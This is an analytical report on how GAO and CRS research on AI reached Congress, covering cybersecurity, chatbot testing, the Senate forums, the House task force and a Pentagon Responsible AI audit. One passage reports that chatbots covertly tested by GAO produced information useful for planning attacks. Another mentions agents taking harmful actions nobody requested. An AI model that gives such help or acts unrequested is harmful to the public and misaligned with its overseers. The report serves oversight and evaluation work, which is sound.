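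The assessment is most useful to Congress as an account of what is unknown and who holds the missing information. A member could use it as a starting point for a reporting law. It can't show how dangerous a particular frontier model is, because GAO could assess only what developers had disclosed and researchers had been able to measure. It also took 17 months, long enough for developers to release several new models.

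### AI and cybersecurity

GAO's cybersecurity assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), is more current and reaches firmer conclusions. It finds that AI has increased the reach and impact of familiar attacks by helping attackers write more convincing phishing messages, produce deepfakes, and work faster and on a larger scale. More recently, attackers have been using AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

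GAO gives two examples from 2026. In February, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services in a widespread attack on poorly protected devices. The attacker relied on weak passwords and missing login checks, so basic precautions still matter. In June, investigators found that attackers had assigned AI agents to make malicious software harder to detect. Both accounts come from industry reports, and security companies have an interest in publicizing threats.

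Defenders benefit from AI too. They have used some kinds of it for decades, and generative AI now helps them find software flaws and search large amounts of network data quickly. But the new tools also add weaknesses that attackers can exploit. Experts also told GAO about high costs, a shortage of skilled staff, inconsistent regulations and too little data sharing. GAO does not say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

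Its most important finding for frontier models is that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating how well generative AI can attack or defend computer systems. Executive Order 14409 relies on tests of those abilities. Officials can write their own tests, but without agreed criteria, a developer could dispute the result, and two laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same model.

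GAO sets out 16 policy options under four goals.

| Goal | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Improve guidance and basic practices | 4 | Make cybersecurity requirements consistent; share more information about threats |
| Fill gaps in research | 3 | Expand testing environments; study how to manage the identities of AI agents |
| Govern AI tools throughout their use | 7 | Require a person to authorize consequential actions; keep a fallback with predictable results |
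| Strengthen the workforce | 2 | Keep up current security skills; build expertise in AI |

The options under the third goal focus most on the risk of losing control of AI tools. In 2021, GAO gave Mayhem as its example of a system that acts with no human override. Mayhem found and patched software flaws by itself and won a Defense Department contest in 2016. Now one option would require a person to authorize any consequential action that an AI security tool initiates. This would make an AI tool less likely to shut down a hospital's network by mistake, but it would also slow the defense against attackers who are using AI to move faster. Both effects would depend largely on which actions count as consequential.

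Another option would restrict autonomous and unpredictable AI in consequential functions until someone certifies it. Certification requires a standard, but GAO has just reported that no accepted evaluation criteria exist. Congress would probably have to support the research and testing options first, or the restriction could last indefinitely. The 16 options do not include keeping the status quo, which GAO did include in 2025.

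### Covert testing of chatbots

GAO can avoid some of these problems by testing products itself. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the four widely used chatbots GAO covertly tested all produced information that could help someone plan an attack.

A test like this doesn't depend on what a company chooses to disclose, and the company can't prepare for it. Members of Congress can also grasp it much more easily than a list of missing data. One failure proves that a product's safeguards can fail, but testers would need many attempts under controlled conditions to learn how often they fail. To learn how much the product helps a dangerous person, they would need to compare people who use it with people who have only a search engine or a library.

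Covert testing of public products also can't examine the models that companies keep for their own use. A chatbot that gives dangerous information to someone who asks for it has a different fault from an agent that does something harmful that nobody requested. Testers could look for unrequested harm by giving an agent long tasks in a realistic setting and watching what it does, but they would need more time, more technical staff and probably the developer's help. They would also have to repeat the tests often, because a result for one version of a model may not hold for the next.

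## How the work reached the Senate working group, the House task force and committees

Members of Congress rarely say where they got an idea, so it is hard to prove that CRS or GAO influenced them. The weakest evidence is a recorded briefing or testimony, which shows only that members had a chance to hear CRS's or GAO's findings. A citation is somewhat better, since it means someone writing for Congress found a fact worth repeating. The best evidence is a recommendation that Congress or an agency has acted on, though others may have urged the same thing.

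This scale favors GAO because CRS makes no recommendations and its memoranda to members are confidential. A senator could rely on a CRS memorandum while drafting an AI bill without leaving any public sign of it. A lack of evidence for CRS's influence therefore means less than a lack of evidence for GAO's, because GAO staff publish their findings and testify in public.

### The Senate forums and the roadmap

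The Senate working group was two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. In the summer of 2023 they arranged three AI briefings for senators, and between September 13 and December 6 they held nine AI Insight Forums. After a general opening session, the forums covered innovation, jobs, high-impact uses such as lending and health care, elections, privacy and liability, transparency and copyright, long-term risks, and national security. The four senators moderated the forums and invited their colleagues and Senate staff to attend.

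More than 150 experts took part in the forums. The full list, which the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published with its roadmap, includes no one from CRS or GAO. The first forum brought together the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia with union and civil rights leaders. Participants in the later forums came mostly from companies, universities, unions and advocacy groups. Government employment did not rule people out, since a few serving officials took part, including Michigan's secretary of state and Utah's lieutenant governor.

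CRS's absence means little, because its analysts already work for senators and can brief them at any time, and the roadmap does not name the people who gave the summer briefings. GAO's absence is a bit more surprising. Some participants in the forum on high-impact uses wanted developers to test such systems before deployment, and two years earlier GAO had published detailed steps for auditing that kind of testing.

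The forum on long-term risks would also have benefited from a neutral analyst. It included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who have warned of catastrophe, and Andrew Ng, who has been much less worried. According to the senators' summary, participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" but mostly agreed on the need for more research, including standard baselines for assessing risk. The summary does not show how much of the disagreement was about evidence and how much about which risks are worth taking.

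The roadmap followed in May 2024. Its most prominent proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense. The senators also encouraged committees to consider safety rules based on what AI systems can do, and to work out when developers should have to test a model before releasing it. They wanted committees to define artificial general intelligence and estimate how likely it was and how dangerous it would be. They suggested consulting experts on this but did not assign the work to CRS or GAO, though either could have started it.

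The roadmap never mentions CRS and refers to GAO's work only once. The senators support a report from the Comptroller General identifying the main federal laws and regulations that affect AI innovation, including the ability of companies of all sizes to compete. Their support did not oblige GAO to write one, because a roadmap from four senators is neither a law nor a committee report. The report would also be limited in scope, because it would not show how well those laws protect people from unsafe systems.

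Some of the senators' other positions resemble GAO's. They wanted agencies to test AI systems properly when buying them, which GAO's framework also recommends, but many other people wanted this too. They also wanted the Energy Information Administration to include data centers in its regular surveys. GAO later found that the data on generative AI's energy use were patchy, but the senators can't have taken their suggestion from that study because it came out nearly a year afterward.

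### The House task force

GAO's part in the House task force's work is easier to document. Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries received the task force's report on December 17, 2024, according to the Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024). Members had consulted the committees responsible for each subject while preparing it. The report lists a session on health care with STAA, GAO's science and technology team. GAO had published an assessment of AI tools for patient care in November 2020, so the team had findings to present. The listing does not show what the staff told members or whether it changed anyone's mind.

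The task force's report also repeats figures from GAO, including its statement that 27% of US farms or ranches used precision agriculture, which means managing crops or livestock with tools such as sensors and satellite positioning. GAO based this figure on Agriculture Department data, so it was mainly passing on another agency's work in a form that Congress trusted. The figure is a poor measure of AI use, since a tractor can follow a satellite-guided path without AI.

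The task force took its count of about 200 federal uses of AI from a 2023 GAO study, but GAO counted about 1,200 in that study, across 20 of the 23 agencies it examined. GAO's total included planned uses, which probably explains most of the difference. A member who remembered only the smaller number would underestimate how much AI the agencies expected to adopt.

A more important finding of the study than the count was that there was no government-wide guidance on how agencies should acquire and use AI. GAO made 35 recommendations on this and other gaps. The two borrowed figures show that GAO was a convenient source of facts for the task force. Evidence that GAO shaped the task force's policies would have to come from the task force's recommendations, or from members and aides explaining how they arrived at them.

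CRS's contribution is harder to trace. An aide who draws on a confidential memorandum has no public document to cite, and the committees that the task force consulted can all ask CRS for help. The Senate working group and the House task force both finished too early to use GAO's 2025 assessment of generative AI's effects or R48555, the general report on regulation that CRS published in June 2025. They could have used GAO's 2021 accountability framework and CRS's 2023 paper on generative AI, but neither fully covered the choices that frontier models posed for Congress.

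### Ariga's testimony to the Senate

Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on May 16, 2023, about the government's own use of AI. Sam Altman made his licensing proposal to another Senate panel the same day. Ariga's written statement contains no formal recommendation to Congress.

Ariga argued that the government needed to do more than react to AI and that agencies needed independent audits of their systems, and offered GAO's framework as a guide. Ariga also passed on a warning from the experts who had helped with the framework that an agency that buys a commercial system may have little access to key information about it.

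Much of the testimony concerned staffing. At a GAO roundtable in October 2021, one official had described an agency with more than 2,000 vacancies for people with digital skills. Others had said that federal pay was uncompetitive and that many candidates would not wait out the government's slow hiring. Ariga described a digital services academy, similar to the military academies, as a possible remedy. Participants thought it might do better to offer master's degrees than undergraduate ones, because agencies needed people who could lead projects.

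It is hard to credit GAO with an idea such as the academy, which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and another federal advisory group had already suggested. Even if Congress had created the academy, GAO would have been only one of several influences. Gary Peters, who chaired the hearing, later joined Ed Markey in asking GAO to assess generative AI, and GAO began that work six months after Ariga testified. The hearing may have encouraged the request, but so may the success of ChatGPT.

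The connection is firmer for GAO's study of agencies' AI plans, which was already under way when Ariga told senators about it in a footnote to the hearing statement. That study produced the total of 1,200 uses, and the House task force drew on it the following year.

The framework that Ariga promoted also reached the Defense Department. In November 2023 the department issued a new data and AI strategy that included the framework's four principles, and GAO marked a recommendation about the department's AI strategy as implemented. An implemented recommendation is the best evidence of influence, but the change here was to the wording of a strategy. GAO's next audit examined what the department was doing in practice.

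### From a Senate request to the Defense Department audit

In 2024, the Senate Armed Services Committee's report on the fiscal 2025 defense bill directed GAO to review how the Defense Department was carrying out and overseeing its guidance on Responsible AI. The department uses this term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO began the audit in September 2024 and published it on October 14, 2026, as GAO-27-107837.

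The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and six tenets for applying them in 2021. Its 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. GAO explains that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sets policy, while the military services and defense agencies carry out most of the work. GAO therefore had to examine both the central office and the organizations that use AI.

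GAO surveyed ten of those organizations, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and Defense Intelligence Agency, about one use of AI each. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives many of the results.

| Subject | Results from the ten organizations |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies in guidance | 9 had set them up or started to |
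| Oversight activities in guidance | 7 had taken steps to set them up |
| Monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment | 7 expected it to be continuous; 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some; 4 had not |
| Requirements that matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said there were none for the selected use |

The organizations had made more progress setting up oversight bodies than writing requirements, which is usually harder. The three "don't know" answers on monitoring are especially troubling because monitoring is one of the four GAO principles the department included in its 2023 strategy.

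CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026 and that the real number was probably higher. GAO's ten cases are less than 3% of that total, and GAO warned that they could not represent the whole department, but they do show that the gaps exist. The Air Force complained in one survey response that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Ariga had described much the same problem to senators two years earlier.

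GAO's findings about the central office do not depend on the sample. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four organizations told GAO that during the gap they had problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting other organizations' practices while it was building its own oversight system. The council started meeting again during GAO's audit, which may have prompted the change. It still has no charter, so it could easily lapse again.

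Staffing was worse. A 2023 memo had authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an AI ethicist, but the CDAO had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) led with that figure, which is easier to grasp than progress on the 2022 plan. In April 2026, the office's records showed that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete.

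The department was also reorganizing. On August 14, 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), a short public paper updated that December, covered the change. An aide could read about the reorganization there ten months before GAO reported that officials were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while it continued.

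The survey also predates the department's January 2026 AI strategy, although GAO updated its information on the ten cases through March. The strategy calls for an "AI first" fighting force and puts more emphasis on speed. Under the strategy, Responsible AI should use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about limits of this kind, which some developers would regard as safeguards.

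GAO recommended that the CDAO address the shortage of Responsible AI staff and write a charter for the council setting out its roles, responsibilities and how often it meets. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, though its agreement on staffing seems to conflict with what CDAO officials had told the auditors about the vacancies. On October 24, EconoTimes reported that both recommendations were still open, with no completion date.

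The department's record is another reason for caution. In an earlier study, GAO had recommended a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. The department partially agreed, and in August 2024 it said it would finish assigning job codes to AI roles by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Across all subjects, the department had implemented 17 of the 79 recommendations that GAO listed as priorities in its previous annual letter, according to the website Legis1.

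GAO therefore also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. Congress could do so in a defense bill, which would legally require the department to follow advice it can now put off. It could also set a deadline and provide money for the vacant posts.

The department has until mid-April 2027 to tell Congress how it is responding to the two new recommendations. By then a new Congress will have taken office, and members of the committee that requested the audit can ask how many of the other seven posts the department has filled.
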